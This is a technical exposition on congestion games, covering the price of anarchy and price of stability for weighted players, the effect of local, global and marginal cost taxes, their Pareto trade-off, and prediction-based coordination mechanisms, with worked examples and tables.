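For linear costs, Kashaev (2025), in *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting*, gave a new proof that the price of anarchy with weighted players is (3+√5)/2 ≈ 2.618. The proof replaces the problem of finding the optimum with a semidefinite program, an optimization problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The variables of the dual program are a number yⱼ for each player j, a vector for each strategy of each player, and one further vector v₀. Any values that satisfy the dual's constraints give the lower bound Σ yⱼ − ½·|v₀|² on the optimum.

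Kashaev builds such a choice from an equilibrium. Each yⱼ is a fixed multiple αβ of player j's equilibrium cost, where α² = 2/√5 and β = 1/α − α/2. The vector v₀ has one entry for each resource, −β times its equilibrium load times the square root of its linear coefficient. The strategy vectors have similar entries with the player's weight in place of the load. The statement that no player gains by switching then becomes one of the dual's constraints. The squared length of v₀ is at most β² times the equilibrium's cost, so

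optimum ≥ (αβ − β²/2)·(cost of the equilibrium) = 0.382·(cost of the equilibrium),

and 1/0.382 is 2.618. Kulkarni and Mirrokni had earlier obtained the bound from a different convex program. Kashaev's version also allows a player's weight to differ from one resource to another, and it extends to coarse correlated equilibria. The method depends on the social cost being quadratic, so polynomial costs of higher degree would need larger programs, which Kashaev leaves as an open question.

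### The weighted price of stability

Weights have a far greater effect on the best equilibrium. The price of stability is less than d + 1 without weights. For weighted games, *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* proves a lower bound that grows like (Φ_d/2)^(d+1), and the price of anarchy gives the upper bound Φ_d^(d+1). The best equilibrium of a weighted game can therefore be almost as bad, on this scale, as the worst one, although the two bounds differ by a factor of 2^(d+1).

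The potential method does not work here, because weighted games with costs of degree 2 or more have no potential function in general. The lower bound comes from games in which the players' weights form a geometric sequence, as in the chain above. The chain's optimum is an equilibrium, so its price of stability is 1. In the new games each player's choice affects a window of other players, and a process of elimination like the one in the unweighted game leaves a single equilibrium, even among mixed and correlated equilibria. Even if each strategy is a single resource, the price of stability is at least of order 2^d/d.

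For linear costs, weighted games have a potential function, which gives an upper bound of 2 on the price of stability. The unweighted value of 1.577 is a lower bound, since equal weights are a special case. The exact value for weighted games appears to be unknown.

The price of stability still grows exponentially in d when players tolerate costs slightly above their best alternative. If they accept any cost within a factor α of that alternative, where 1 ≤ α < d, the price of stability is at least of order (1+1/α)^d/d. At α = d + 1, the optimum itself is an equilibrium in this sense, as in unweighted games. Every weighted game also has an approximate pure equilibrium that costs at most (d+3)/2 times the optimum. The tolerance it requires is a constant when the weights are nearly equal, and rises towards d + 1 as W, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, grows.

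## Taxes measured against the untaxed price of anarchy, 2010 to 2021

The exact values in the previous sections apply when players bear only the resource costs. A planner who also taxes the resources may be able to steer players towards arrangements with a lower total cost, and the untaxed price of anarchy is the baseline for judging such a tax. Between 2010 and 2021, researchers found taxes that lower the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2 for linear costs and from 12,345 to 877 for costs of degree 6. They also proved that the marginal cost tax, which is ideal when there are infinitely many players who each have a negligible effect, raises the price of anarchy above its untaxed value.

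### How a tax enters the comparison

A tax charges each user of a resource τ(x), which may depend on the load x. Players then respond to the perceived cost F(x) = c(x) + τ(x), which replaces c(x) in the definition of an equilibrium. The social cost still includes only the resource costs c(x), because a tax is a transfer of money that the planner can refund. Rosenthal's potential function works with F in place of c, so an equilibrium always exists.

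In the two-driver game where road B costs 2.1, the only untaxed equilibrium has both drivers on road A. A tax of 0.2 on road A raises each driver's cost of sharing it, including the tax, to 2.2, so one driver moves to B. One driver on each road becomes the only equilibrium, and the social cost falls from 4 to 3.1.

A tax that helps in one game may not improve the worst-case guarantee for the whole class of games. It improves that guarantee only if the price of anarchy of the taxed games is below the exact untaxed value.

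A tax does not necessarily improve the price of anarchy just because it beats an upper bound on the untaxed value. For costs of degree 5, the price of anarchy under the marginal cost tax is 2,124, slightly below the 2005 upper bound of 2,154. The exact untaxed value is 1,514, so the tax makes the guarantee 40 percent worse. A loose lower bound can also make a real improvement impossible to prove. For degree 6, a tax with a price of anarchy of 877 achieves about a fourteenth of the exact untaxed value, but the 2005 lower bound of 85 was too low to prove that the tax helps.

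### Taxes for linear costs

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos began the study of taxes for players of finite size with *Taxes for Linear Atomic Congestion Games* (2010), which considers both local and global taxes. A local tax on a resource depends only on that resource's cost function. A global tax may also depend on the other resources and on the strategies available to each player. In a road network, the planner may need to know every driver's origin and destination to set a global tax, and may have to change the tax when one driver's destination changes.

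The simplest local tax is a constant. Suppose each resource with cost ax + b carries a tax of a·t, whatever its load. For c(x) = x, the condition that no player gains by switching becomes

Σ x·(x + t) ≤ Σ y·(x + 1 + t).

Moving the tax on the left to the other side gives

Σ x² ≤ Σ [y·(x + 1 + t) − t·x].

*When Smoothness is Not Enough* calls this rearrangement generalized smoothness. It accounts for the felt costs no longer adding up to the social cost. For a suitable t, the bracket on each resource is at most (1+t)·y² + (1−t)·x², so the ratio is at most (1+t)/t = 1 + 1/t.

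A larger tax gives a better bound, as long as the inequality for the bracket holds. When y = 1, its right side minus its left side is (1−t)·x(x−1), which is never negative for a whole number x and t ≤ 1. At high loads only the quadratic terms matter, and (1+t)·y² − xy + (1−t)·x² stays nonnegative only if t is at most √3/2 ≈ 0.866. At t = √3/2 the inequality holds for all whole-number loads, and the bound is 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.155. Caragiannis and his co-authors found this value, and no constant local tax gives a lower one. The constant part b of the cost needs no tax.

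This improvement from 2.5 to 2.155 does not extend to every game. Suppose a single driver chooses between a road with cost x and a road that always costs 1.5. Without a tax, the driver takes the first road at a cost of 1, which is optimal. With the tax, the first road costs the driver 1.866, so the driver takes the second, and the social cost rises to 1.5.

With a global tax the value falls to 2. Suppose the planner knows the optimum and taxes each user of a resource with cost x by y, the resource's load in the optimum. The equilibrium condition is then

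Σ x·(x + y) ≤ Σ y·(x + 1 + y).

The xy terms cancel, which leaves Σ x² ≤ Σ (y² + y). For whole numbers, y² + y is at most 2y², so the cost of the equilibrium is at most twice that of the optimum.

### Global taxes and the limit of efficient computation

The planner in this proof needs the optimum, which is hard to compute. Instead, the planner can let each player split into fractions that follow different strategies, and choose the fractions that minimize Σ (v² + v), where v is the resulting load on a resource. A computer can solve this convex problem efficiently. If the tax is v instead of y, the same cancellation gives Σ x² ≤ Σ (v² + v). The true optimum is one of the possible choices in the convex problem, so Σ (v² + v) ≤ Σ (y² + y), and the bound of 2 still holds.

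Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, extended this approach to a wide range of cost functions. In place of v·c(v), their convex problem uses the average of P·c(P), where P is a random load with a Poisson distribution and mean v. The Poisson distribution describes the load when many players each choose the resource independently with a small probability. For c(x) = x the average is v² + v. The price of anarchy under their taxes exceeds the largest value of

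(average of P·c(P) when the mean is x) / (x·c(x))

over whole numbers x ≥ 1 by no more than an arbitrarily small error. For c(x) = x² the ratio is 1 + 3/x + 1/x², which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 5. For x^d the maximum is the (d+1)th Bell number, which counts the ways to sort d + 1 distinct objects into groups. The sequence for d = 1 to 6 is 2, 5, 15, 52, 203 and 877.

Bilò and Vinci (2019), in *Dynamic taxes for polynomial congestion games*, had already obtained these values with global taxes that depend on the load. They linked the values to the Touchard polynomials, such as x³ + 3x² + x, which are the averages of powers of a Poisson variable. They and Caragiannis's team each conjectured that their own taxes were optimal.

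Paccagnan and Gairing confirmed the conjectures for efficiently computable taxes. They proved that approximating the lowest social cost within any factor below the Bell number is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for many problems widely believed to have none. Their proof uses games in which players either coordinate on an arrangement with low social cost or end up in one whose social cost is greater by a factor of exactly the Bell number.

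Taxes that were quick to compute and guaranteed a price of anarchy below the Bell number for correlated equilibria would contradict that result. Algorithms can quickly compute a correlated equilibrium of a taxed game, and the lowest-cost arrangement in it costs at most the price of anarchy times the optimum. Computing the taxes and then the equilibrium would therefore solve the NP-hard problem. The same argument applies to information campaigns or any other efficient intervention with such a guarantee. Good equilibria can also be hard to find. With cubic costs, every untaxed game has an equilibrium that costs at most 3.322 times the optimum, yet it is NP-hard to find an arrangement that is always within a factor below 15.

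For weighted players, *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (2023) gives efficiently computable taxes that achieve the same Bell numbers as the price of anarchy, up to an arbitrarily small error. The paper's matching lower bound holds for every intervention that treats identical players alike, even with unlimited computing power. The untaxed price of anarchy is higher for weighted games than for unweighted ones, so taxes reduce it by slightly more, from 2.618 to 2 for linear costs and from 9.909 to 5 for quadratic costs.

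The untaxed baseline must also cover the same class of games as the tax. Paccagnan and Gairing show that the limit falls if the part of the cost that depends on load is small. For costs ax + b in which a is never greater than b, it is 3/2 instead of 2. But the untaxed price of anarchy falls too. If the three-player game of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias has cost 2(x + 1) on each g-resource and x + 1 on each h-resource, each player's cost is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 in the bad equilibrium and 4 + 2 = 6 in the optimum. The ratio is 5/3, and the resource inequality with μ = 1/4 and λ = 5/4 implies that no game in this class has a higher ratio. The taxes therefore lower the guarantee from 1.667 to 1.5, a much smaller gain than a comparison with 2.5 would suggest.

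### A linear program for the best local tax

Local taxes cannot lower the price of anarchy to 2. A game of parallel links, which Awerbuch and colleagues used for their 2005 lower bound, shows why they cannot lower it below 2. Every link has cost x. Group k has T/k! links with k users each in equilibrium, and each player can choose only between their equilibrium link and their link in the optimum. Since the links have the same cost function, a local tax must be the same for all of them. A player who switches alone faces the same load, and so the same cost plus tax, which makes the arrangement an equilibrium under every local tax. As the number of groups grows, its cost tends to T·Σ k²/k! = 2eT and the optimum's to T·Σ k/k! = eT, which gives a ratio of 2. With cost x^d, the same calculation gives the (d+1)th Bell number.

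Paccagnan and colleagues found the best local tax for every degree with a linear program. It describes each resource by three numbers: its load x in the equilibrium, its load y in the optimum, and the overlap z, which is the number of players who use it in both. When a player switches to their optimal strategy, they leave some of the x − z players who use the resource only in the equilibrium or join it as one of the y − z who use it only in the optimum. For the z players in both groups nothing changes on this resource. Adding up the comparisons of all players gives

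Σ [(x − z)·F(x) − (y − z)·F(x+1)] ≤ 0.

For a cost function c and at most n players, the program chooses the felt costs F(1), …, F(n) and a number ρ. It makes ρ as large as possible subject to

y·c(y) − ρ·x·c(x) + (x − z)·F(x) − (y − z)·F(x+1) ≥ 0

for all whole numbers x, y and z that can occur together, with F(0) and F(n+1) set to 0. Adding this constraint over all resources and using the equilibrium condition gives

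cost of the optimum − ρ·(cost of the equilibrium) ≥ 0.

The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/ρ, and Paccagnan and colleagues prove that it equals 1/ρ. They also prove that solving the program separately for x, x², …, x^d is enough. The tax on a polynomial is the sum of the taxes on its terms, weighted by their coefficients. The price of anarchy for the class is the largest of the values 1/ρ.

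The same constraints give the untaxed value if F must be proportional to the resource cost. Only comparisons between felt costs matter to the players, so for linear costs we can set F(x) = ν·x and let the program choose ν. If F rises with load, the constraint is hardest to satisfy when the overlap is as small as possible, and with enough players that is z = 0. What remains is

y² − ρ·x² + ν·[x² − y(x+1)] ≥ 0.

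The constraint requires ρ ≤ 1 − ν when x = y = 1, and 4ρ ≤ 1 + ν when x = 2 and y = 1. The largest ρ that satisfies both is 2/5, at ν = 3/5, so the price of anarchy is 5/2. Dividing the constraint by ν gives the resource inequality from the untaxed proof, with λ = 1/ν = 5/3 and μ = 1 − ρ/ν = 1/3.

When the program can choose F freely, 1/ρ falls to 2.012. Paccagnan and colleagues build the solution one load at a time. For c(x) = x, they start from F(1) = 1 and make each F(x+1) as large as the constraints allow, which gives F(2) = 2 − ρ ≈ 1.503 and F(3) = 1 − 4ρ + 2F(2) ≈ 2.018. Multiplying these felt costs by 2.012 ensures that no tax is negative, and the taxes per user are then about 1.01, 1.02, 1.06, 1.19 and 1.41 for loads from 1 to 5. The best tax is almost constant when few players share a resource, which helps explain why the constant tax does nearly as well.

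The value 2.012 is also the untaxed price of anarchy of games in which each player chooses a single resource and all resources have cost x. As in the game of parallel links, a local tax cannot remove the worst equilibrium in these games, so no local tax achieves a lower price of anarchy. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020), in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, independently derived 2.012 with a similar linear program. Their taxes for degrees 4 and 5 give prices of anarchy of 65.12 and 641.32, compared with the optimal 55.45 and 220.4.

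### The comparison for degrees 1 to 6

The table gives the price of anarchy without taxes and under four kinds of tax. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the values also hold for coarse correlated equilibria.

| Degree d | No tax | Global tax | Best local tax | Best constant local tax | Marginal cost tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2 | 2.012 | 2.155 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9.583 | 5 | 5.101 | 5.333 | 13.00 |
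| 3 | 41.54 | 15 | 15.55 | 18.36 | 57.36 |
| 4 | 267.6 | 52 | 55.45 | 89.41 | 391.0 |
| 5 | 1,514 | 203 | 220.4 | 469.7 | 2,124 |
| 6 | 12,345 | 877 | 967.5 | 3,326 | 21,337 |

The benefit of taxes grows quickly with the degree. The best local tax lowers the price of anarchy by about a fifth for linear costs and by more than nine tenths for degree 6. Global information adds little, since the price of anarchy under the best local tax is less than 1 percent higher than under the best global tax for linear costs and about 10 percent higher for degree 6.

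Constant taxes do well only at low degrees. For quadratic costs the best one is 3 times the coefficient of x², and the proof uses the inequality

y·(x+1)² + 3y − 3x ≤ 4y³ + x³/4.

When y = 1, the right side exceeds the left by x(x−2)²/4, which is never negative. The bound is 4/(3/4) = 16/3. At degree 6, the price of anarchy under the best constant tax is more than three times that under the best local tax, but a little over a quarter of the untaxed value.

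### Why marginal cost taxes are worse than none

The marginal cost tax charges each user of a resource for the extra cost that their presence imposes on the other users:

τ(x) = (x − 1)·(c(x) − c(x−1)).

For c(x) = x the tax is x − 1, and the felt cost is 2x − 1.

In the three-player cyclic game, suppose each g-resource has cost x/2 and each h-resource has cost x. Each player's cost is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if all choose their small sets {gᵢ, hᵢ}, and 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5 if all choose their large sets {gᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂}.

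| Large sets in use | Player's cost of staying | Cost after switching alone to the small set | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tax | 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | no |
| With the tax (felt costs) | 0.5 + 3 + 3 = 6.5 | 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 | yes |

Without the tax, the small sets are the only equilibrium, and they are optimal. The tax adds an equilibrium that costs three times as much. In that equilibrium, the tax raises a player's cost of staying by 2 but the cost of switching by 2.5, because the switching player would be the third user of an h-resource and would pay a tax of 2 there.

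No game with linear costs does worse than this. Rearranging the equilibrium condition as before gives

Σ x² ≤ Σ [y·(2x+1) − x·(2x−1) + x²],

and on each resource the bracket is at most 3y². When y = 1 the difference is (x−1)(x−2), which is never negative for whole numbers. The price of anarchy under the tax is therefore exactly 3, compared with 2.5 without it. Paccagnan and colleagues also give an example with only two drivers on roads of cost x, in which the tax raises the cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6.

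With quadratic costs the harm is greater. Suppose three players each have a resource hᵢ with cost x² and a private resource with cost 5x². Player i chooses either hᵢ alone or the other two players' h-resources together with the private one. If all choose the second option, each player's cost is 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, compared with 1 if all choose the first. The felt cost of an h-resource with load 2 is 2³ − 1³ = 7, so staying has a felt cost of 7 + 7 + 5 = 19. Switching to hᵢ would raise its load to 3, with a felt cost of 3³ − 2³ = 19 as well. No player gains by switching, so the total cost stays at 13 times the optimum. Without the tax, each player would switch, because hᵢ would cost 9 instead of 13.

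The same tax always makes the optimum an equilibrium. The felt cost is

c(x) + (x − 1)·(c(x) − c(x−1)) = x·c(x) − (x − 1)·c(x−1),

which is the amount by which the resource's total cost rises when its load goes from x − 1 to x. Adding the felt costs from 1 to x gives x·c(x), so the potential function P of the taxed game is equal to the social cost. A player's switch changes their felt cost by exactly the change in social cost. At the optimum no switch can lower the social cost, so no player wants to move, and the price of stability is 1.

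But an equilibrium only rules out improvements by one player at a time. In the linear cyclic game, the social cost is 13.5 when all three players use their large sets. It stays at 13.5 when one player switches to the small set, then falls to 10.5 when a second switches and to 4.5 when the third does. The first player gains nothing by switching, so all three can keep using their large sets, although any two could lower the social cost by switching together.

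With infinitely many tiny players, an arrangement that no small shift of traffic can improve is optimal, because the social cost is a convex function of the loads when costs are polynomial. Marginal cost taxes also become optimal in the limit as the number of players on a fixed network grows and each player's share of the traffic shrinks to zero. But in the games that attain the values in the table, a single player can always raise the load on a resource by a large fraction, no matter how many players there are.

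## Judging an intervention by both measures, 2021 to 2026

For linear costs, the best local tax lowers the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012. Chandan and colleagues proved in a 2021 paper, revised in 2023, that the price of stability under this tax equals the price of anarchy. The tax therefore raises the price of stability for linear costs from 1.577 to 2.012. For quadratic costs, it lowers the price of anarchy from 9.583 to 5.101 but raises the price of stability from 2.361 to 5.101.

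The result holds for all convex costs that do not fall with load and extends to coarse correlated equilibria. Chandan and colleagues also proved that the best local tax is unique, apart from multiplying all felt costs by the same number. Any other local tax therefore has a higher price of anarchy, so no local tax can bring the price of stability below 2.012 without raising the price of anarchy above 2.012.

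### How the tax helps in one game and harms in another

For games with at most two players and linear costs, the best local tax, computed by a linear program, lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 5/3. On a resource with cost ax, the tax charges a lone user 2a/3 and each of two users a/3. Including the tax, each user's cost is 5a/3 with one user and 7a/3 with two, so a second user multiplies it by 1.4, compared with 2 without the tax.

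This flatter felt cost removes some bad equilibria. In the two-player game that attains the untaxed value of 2, each player i has a resource Aᵢ with cost 2x and a resource Bᵢ with cost x. In the bad equilibrium, player i uses the other player's A and both Bs at a cost of 6, and switching to Aᵢ and Bᵢ would also cost 6. With the tax, the felt cost is 8 for staying and 7 for switching, so each player prefers to switch.

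But a flatter felt cost also makes players more willing to crowd together. Suppose one driver has to use a shared road with cost x, and another chooses between that road and a private road with cost 1.45x. Without a tax, the second driver compares 2 with 1.45 and takes the private road, which is optimal at a total cost of 2.45. With the tax, the felt cost is 2.333 on the shared road and 2.417 on the private road, so the driver takes the shared road and the total cost rises to 4. As the private road's coefficient falls towards 1.4, the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the optimal cost approaches 5/3, the price of anarchy for two players. This game has only one equilibrium, so its ratio is also a lower bound on the price of stability.

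Chandan and colleagues use the same design for any number of players n. Scale the costs so that c(1) = 1 and F(1) = 1. All n players can use one shared resource with cost c(x). Of these, y have no other choice, and each of the others also has a private resource with cost F(n)·c(x) plus a tiny surcharge. A player alone on a private resource has a felt cost just above F(n). The shared resource never has a felt cost above F(n), because the best F does not fall with load. All players therefore crowd onto the shared resource in the only equilibrium, and the ratio to the cost of the arrangement that uses the private resources is

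n·c(n) / (y·c(y) + (n − y)·F(n)).

For the best y, this ratio is exactly the price of anarchy. In the linear program, the constraint for a resource that all n players use in equilibrium is

y·c(y) − ρ·n·c(n) + (n − y)·F(n) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds with equality for at least one y, since otherwise ρ could be larger. Solving that equality for 1/ρ gives the ratio above. The price of stability is thus at least 1/ρ, and it cannot exceed the price of anarchy, which is 1/ρ.

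The table shows this for c(x) = x and games with at most n players, using the best tax for each n. In each case, one player has only one available strategy.

| Players n | Coefficient F(n) of each private resource | Cost if all share | Cost if n − 1 use private resources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.400 | 4 | 2.40 | 1.667 |
| 3 | 1.857 | 9 | 4.71 | 1.909 |
| 4 | 2.361 | 16 | 8.08 | 1.980 |
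| 5 | 2.881 | 25 | 12.52 | 1.996 |

As the limit on the number of players rises, the ratio tends to 2.012.

The marginal cost tax has the opposite effect on felt costs. When a second user joins a resource with cost x, the felt cost rises from 1 to 3. Players then avoid crowded resources, but are also reluctant to leave a bad arrangement if switching would raise the load elsewhere.

| Felt costs | F(2)/F(1), linear | Price of anarchy and stability, linear | F(2)/F(1), quadratic | Price of anarchy and stability, quadratic |
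|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best local tax for the price of anarchy | 1.503 | 2.012 and 2.012 | 1.804 | 5.101 and 5.101 |
| No tax | 2 | 2.5 and 1.577 | 4 | 9.583 and 2.361 |
| Marginal cost tax | 3 | 3 and 1 | 7 | 13 and 1 |

No other local tax has a price of stability of 1, apart from rescalings. This follows from a game in which k − 1 players are committed to a shared resource and one more player chooses between it and a private one. If the felt cost F(k) is not proportional to the rise in social cost that the extra player causes, then for some coefficient of the private resource the player makes the socially worse choice, and the game's only equilibrium is not optimal.

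### The trade-off curve

Each local tax results in a price of anarchy and a price of stability. One such pair dominates another if neither of its values is higher and at least one is lower. The undominated pairs form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which for linear costs runs from (2.012, 2.012) to (3, 1).

Similar curves exist for other problems. In *The Pareto Frontier of Inefficiency in Mechanism Design*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and Lazos (2018) studied how to assign jobs to machines whose speeds depend on the job. They found that two standard payment rules, first-price and second-price, lie at opposite ends of the frontier, and they designed a family of rules that fills the space between them. Chandan and colleagues note that in this problem too, the rule with the lowest price of anarchy has a price of stability equal to its price of anarchy.

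For congestion games the exact curve is unknown, but Chandan and colleagues confine it between an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit turns the untaxed proof for the price of stability into an optimization. That proof combines two facts about a selected equilibrium: no player gains by switching, and the potential P is no higher than at the optimum. With a tax, both facts concern the felt costs F. Write S(x) for F(1) + … + F(x). If F does not fall with load, it is enough that every resource satisfies

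y·c(y) − γ·x·c(x) + [x·F(x) − y·F(x+1)] + κ·[S(x) − S(y)] ≥ 0

for some κ ≥ 0. Over all resources, neither bracket has a positive sum, so γ times the equilibrium's cost is at most the optimum's, and the price of stability is at most 1/γ.

F is given in the untaxed proof, but here the planner chooses F, γ and κ to make γ as large as possible. To cap the price of anarchy at Π, the planner adds the constraints of the earlier linear program and requires ρ to be at least 1/Π. The problem is nonlinear only because κ multiplies F, so a computer can try different values of κ and solve a linear program for each.

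The resulting tax guarantees a pair of values for the price of anarchy and the price of stability, so the true curve cannot lie above that pair. The curve may lie below it, because the equilibrium used in the proof need not be the best one.

For the lower limit, Chandan and colleagues vary the crowding game. Of u players, v must use the shared resource. Each of the others also has a private resource, which costs just enough that they join the shared resource once the players before them have. The only equilibrium is again for everyone to use the shared resource. The equilibrium's cost relative to the optimum is lower if felt costs are higher at heavy loads, because players then avoid crowding unless the private resources are very expensive.

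A cap on the price of anarchy limits how high the perceived cost F(x) can be at each load x. The constraints bound F(x+1) by an expression that increases with F(x), so one choice of F is the highest possible at every load. The congestion game with the worst ratio under this F gives a lower bound on the price of stability for every local tax that satisfies the cap.

The upper and lower bounds meet at the two ends of the curve, but a gap can remain in between. It is an open question whether global taxes, which can depend on the whole game, face a similar trade-off.

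### Untaxed games lie above the curve

Each end of the curve improves one value of the untaxed pair and worsens the other, but some taxes between the ends dominate that pair. The table gives the results of Chandan and colleagues for degrees 1 to 4, which hold for any number of players.

| Degree d | Untaxed price of anarchy | Untaxed price of stability | Price of stability with the price of anarchy kept | Price of anarchy with the price of stability kept |
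|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 1.577 | at most 1.418 | at most 2.381 |
| 2 | 9.583 | 2.361 | at most 1.156 | at most 7.044 |
| 3 | 41.536 | 3.322 | at most 1.290 | at most 22.930 |
| 4 | 267.643 | 4.398 | at most 1.135 | at most 88.895 |

For degree 4, a tax can cut the price of anarchy by two thirds without raising the price of stability. The figures in the last two columns are upper bounds, so better taxes may exist.

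A simple tax for linear costs shows where the room for improvement lies. Suppose a resource with cost x has no tax while it has at most three users, and a tax of x/10 per user from the fourth user on. The three-player game with ratio 5/2 never has more than three users on a resource, even after one player switches, so its bad equilibrium survives. No game does worse than 5/2, because the inequality

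y² − (2/5)·x² + (3/5)·[x·F(x) − y·F(x+1)] ≥ 0

still holds for all whole-number loads. For x up to 2 the tax does not affect it. At x = 3 and y = 1, the left side is 0.4 without the tax and 0.16 with it, and there is more room at higher loads. The price of anarchy is therefore still exactly 2.5.

The price of stability does improve, because its worst games depend on heavily loaded resources. With this tax, all whole-number loads satisfy

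43y² − 28x² + 15·[x·F(x) − y·F(x+1)] + 28·[S(x) − S(y)] ≥ 0,

so the price of stability is at most 43/28 ≈ 1.536, compared with 1.577 without the tax. The optimized tax of Chandan and colleagues does better, at 1.418.

The table also shows that the tax with the lowest price of anarchy can have a much higher price of stability than another tax. For degree 4, the best local tax has a price of anarchy of 55.45 and, by the equality theorem, the same price of stability. A tax with a price of anarchy of 88.9 has a price of stability of at most 4.398, less than a twelfth as much. The difference is far smaller for linear costs, where the pairs of price of anarchy and price of stability are (2.012, 2.012) and (2.381, 1.577).

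Levying no tax is therefore a dominated choice for degrees 1 to 4, if the planner can use any local tax and judges it by these two measures. Chandan and colleagues left the general case open, and nobody appears to have published a proof for all degrees since.

### Raising costs with a predicted demand

In a coordination mechanism, a planner increases a resource's latency instead of charging money, for example by slowing traffic on a road once it has too many users. The added latency is a real loss, so the mechanism helps only if the benefit from changed behaviour outweighs it.

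*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that, with infinitely many tiny players and linear costs, raising costs on two parallel links can lower the price of anarchy from 4/3 to about 1.19, the best possible. That scheme has to work for any amount of traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the planner a prediction of the traffic. Its mechanism reaches the optimum if the prediction is right and has a bounded loss if the prediction is wrong.

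In 2026, Christodoulou and colleagues extended the idea to all congestion games with polynomial costs, in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*. The planner knows the resources and has a prediction of which players will take part and which strategies will be available to each. A parameter β, which is at most d + 1, sets how much the planner relies on the prediction.

- For each cost function c, define a higher cost h, which lies between c and β·c. For c(x) = x^d it is

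  h(x) = (β/(d+1))·[x^(d+1) − (x−1)^(d+1)] + (1 − β/(d+1))·[x^d − (x−1)^d].

- Find the arrangement of the predicted players that minimizes H, the potential function with h in place of c.
- Leave each resource's cost at c up to its load in that arrangement, and raise it to h for higher loads.

At β = d + 1, h is the cost that drivers feel under the marginal cost tax. In the two-driver game with a road A of cost x and a road B of cost 2.1, β = 2 gives h(x) = 2x − 1 on road A. A lone driver on A still feels a cost of 1, but two drivers there would each feel 3 instead of 2. H is lowest with one driver on each road. The driver on B has no reason to move, because 3 is more than 2.1. This arrangement is the optimum, and neither driver's cost has been raised.

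The same reasoning works in general. A player who leaves the predicted arrangement has cost h on every resource they join. Because the arrangement minimizes H, these costs add up to at least h on the resources they leave, which is no less than the c they incur there now. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, and its cost is the original one. For c(x) = x^d, the part of H due to one resource is

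(β/(d+1))·x^(d+1) + (1 − β/(d+1))·x^d,

which lies between β/(d+1) times x^(d+1) and x^(d+1) itself. Lower powers satisfy the same bounds. This gives

(β/(d+1))·(cost of the arrangement) ≤ H(arrangement) ≤ H(optimum) ≤ cost of the optimum.

If the prediction is right, the game has an equilibrium that costs at most (d+1)/β times the optimum. If it is wrong, however wrong it is, a similar comparison with the potential of the modified game shows that some equilibrium costs at most β(d+1) times the optimum. Both bounds hold for β from 2(d+1)/(d+3) to d + 1. For linear costs, a finer analysis improves the bound for a correct prediction to (√3+1)/(√3+β−1).

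The bound for wrong predictions is smaller when actual loads are far above the predicted ones. For quadratic costs and β = 2, it falls from 6 to 4 if every resource with a raised cost has at least twice its predicted load.

These guarantees apply to a good equilibrium. Every equilibrium of the modified game is also an ε-equilibrium of the original game, with 1 + ε = β. The price of anarchy bound for ε-equilibria therefore applies, and the worst equilibrium costs at most z^(d+1) times the optimum, where z solves z^(d+1) = β(z+1)^d. For linear costs, Christodoulou and colleagues prove a tighter bound. Whether the prediction is right or wrong, every equilibrium of the modified game costs at most 2.5 times the optimum at β = 1 and 6.25 times at β = 2.

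The table sets these guarantees beside the exact values for unmodified games. The entries for the mechanism are upper bounds.

| Costs | β | Best equilibrium, prediction right | Best equilibrium, any prediction | Worst equilibrium, any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | unmodified | 1.577 | 1.577 | 2.5 |
| Linear | 1.5 | 1.224 | 3 | 4.04 |
| Linear | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Quadratic | unmodified | 2.361 | 2.361 | 9.583 |
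| Quadratic | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 13.02 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 36.74 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 1 | 9 | 87.96 |

For quadratic costs, the mechanism's guarantee for a correct prediction is 2.5 at β = 1.2, the smallest value allowed. This is worse than the untaxed price of stability, 2.361, and the guarantee becomes better only if β is above about 1.27. For a wrong prediction, the guarantee is worse than the untaxed price of stability at every β.

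Christodoulou and colleagues show that if a planner requires every equilibrium to be optimal when the prediction is right, the loss from a wrong prediction has no limit. Suppose resources e₁ and e₂ cost x, and e₃ costs a tiny amount ε. Player 1 chooses e₁ or e₂, player 2 chooses e₂ or the pair {e₁, e₃}, and player 3 can only use e₃. The prediction is that only players 1 and 2 will take part. The optimum, with player 1 on e₁ and player 2 on e₂, costs 2. Putting player 1 on e₂ and player 2 on the pair is also an equilibrium, but it costs 2 + ε. To remove it without raising the cost of the optimum, the planner has to make e₃ cost a lone user at least 1. If only player 3 then turns up, the cost is at least 1 instead of ε.

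The requirement in this example is very strict, since the equilibrium it removes is almost optimal. If it is relaxed so that the worst equilibrium may cost 5 percent more than the optimum when the prediction is right, the loss factor for a wrong prediction must still be at least 9. This lower bound falls to 4 at 10 percent and to 1.5 at 20 percent.

### Whether the extra cost counts

The figures for the mechanism and for taxes are based on different definitions of social cost. Christodoulou and colleagues include the raised costs in the cost of an equilibrium and compare it with the optimum under the original costs. Chandan and colleagues and Paccagnan and colleagues leave taxes out of the social cost. The mechanism's bound of 6.25 at β = 2 therefore does not show that it is worse than the marginal cost tax, whose price of anarchy is 3.

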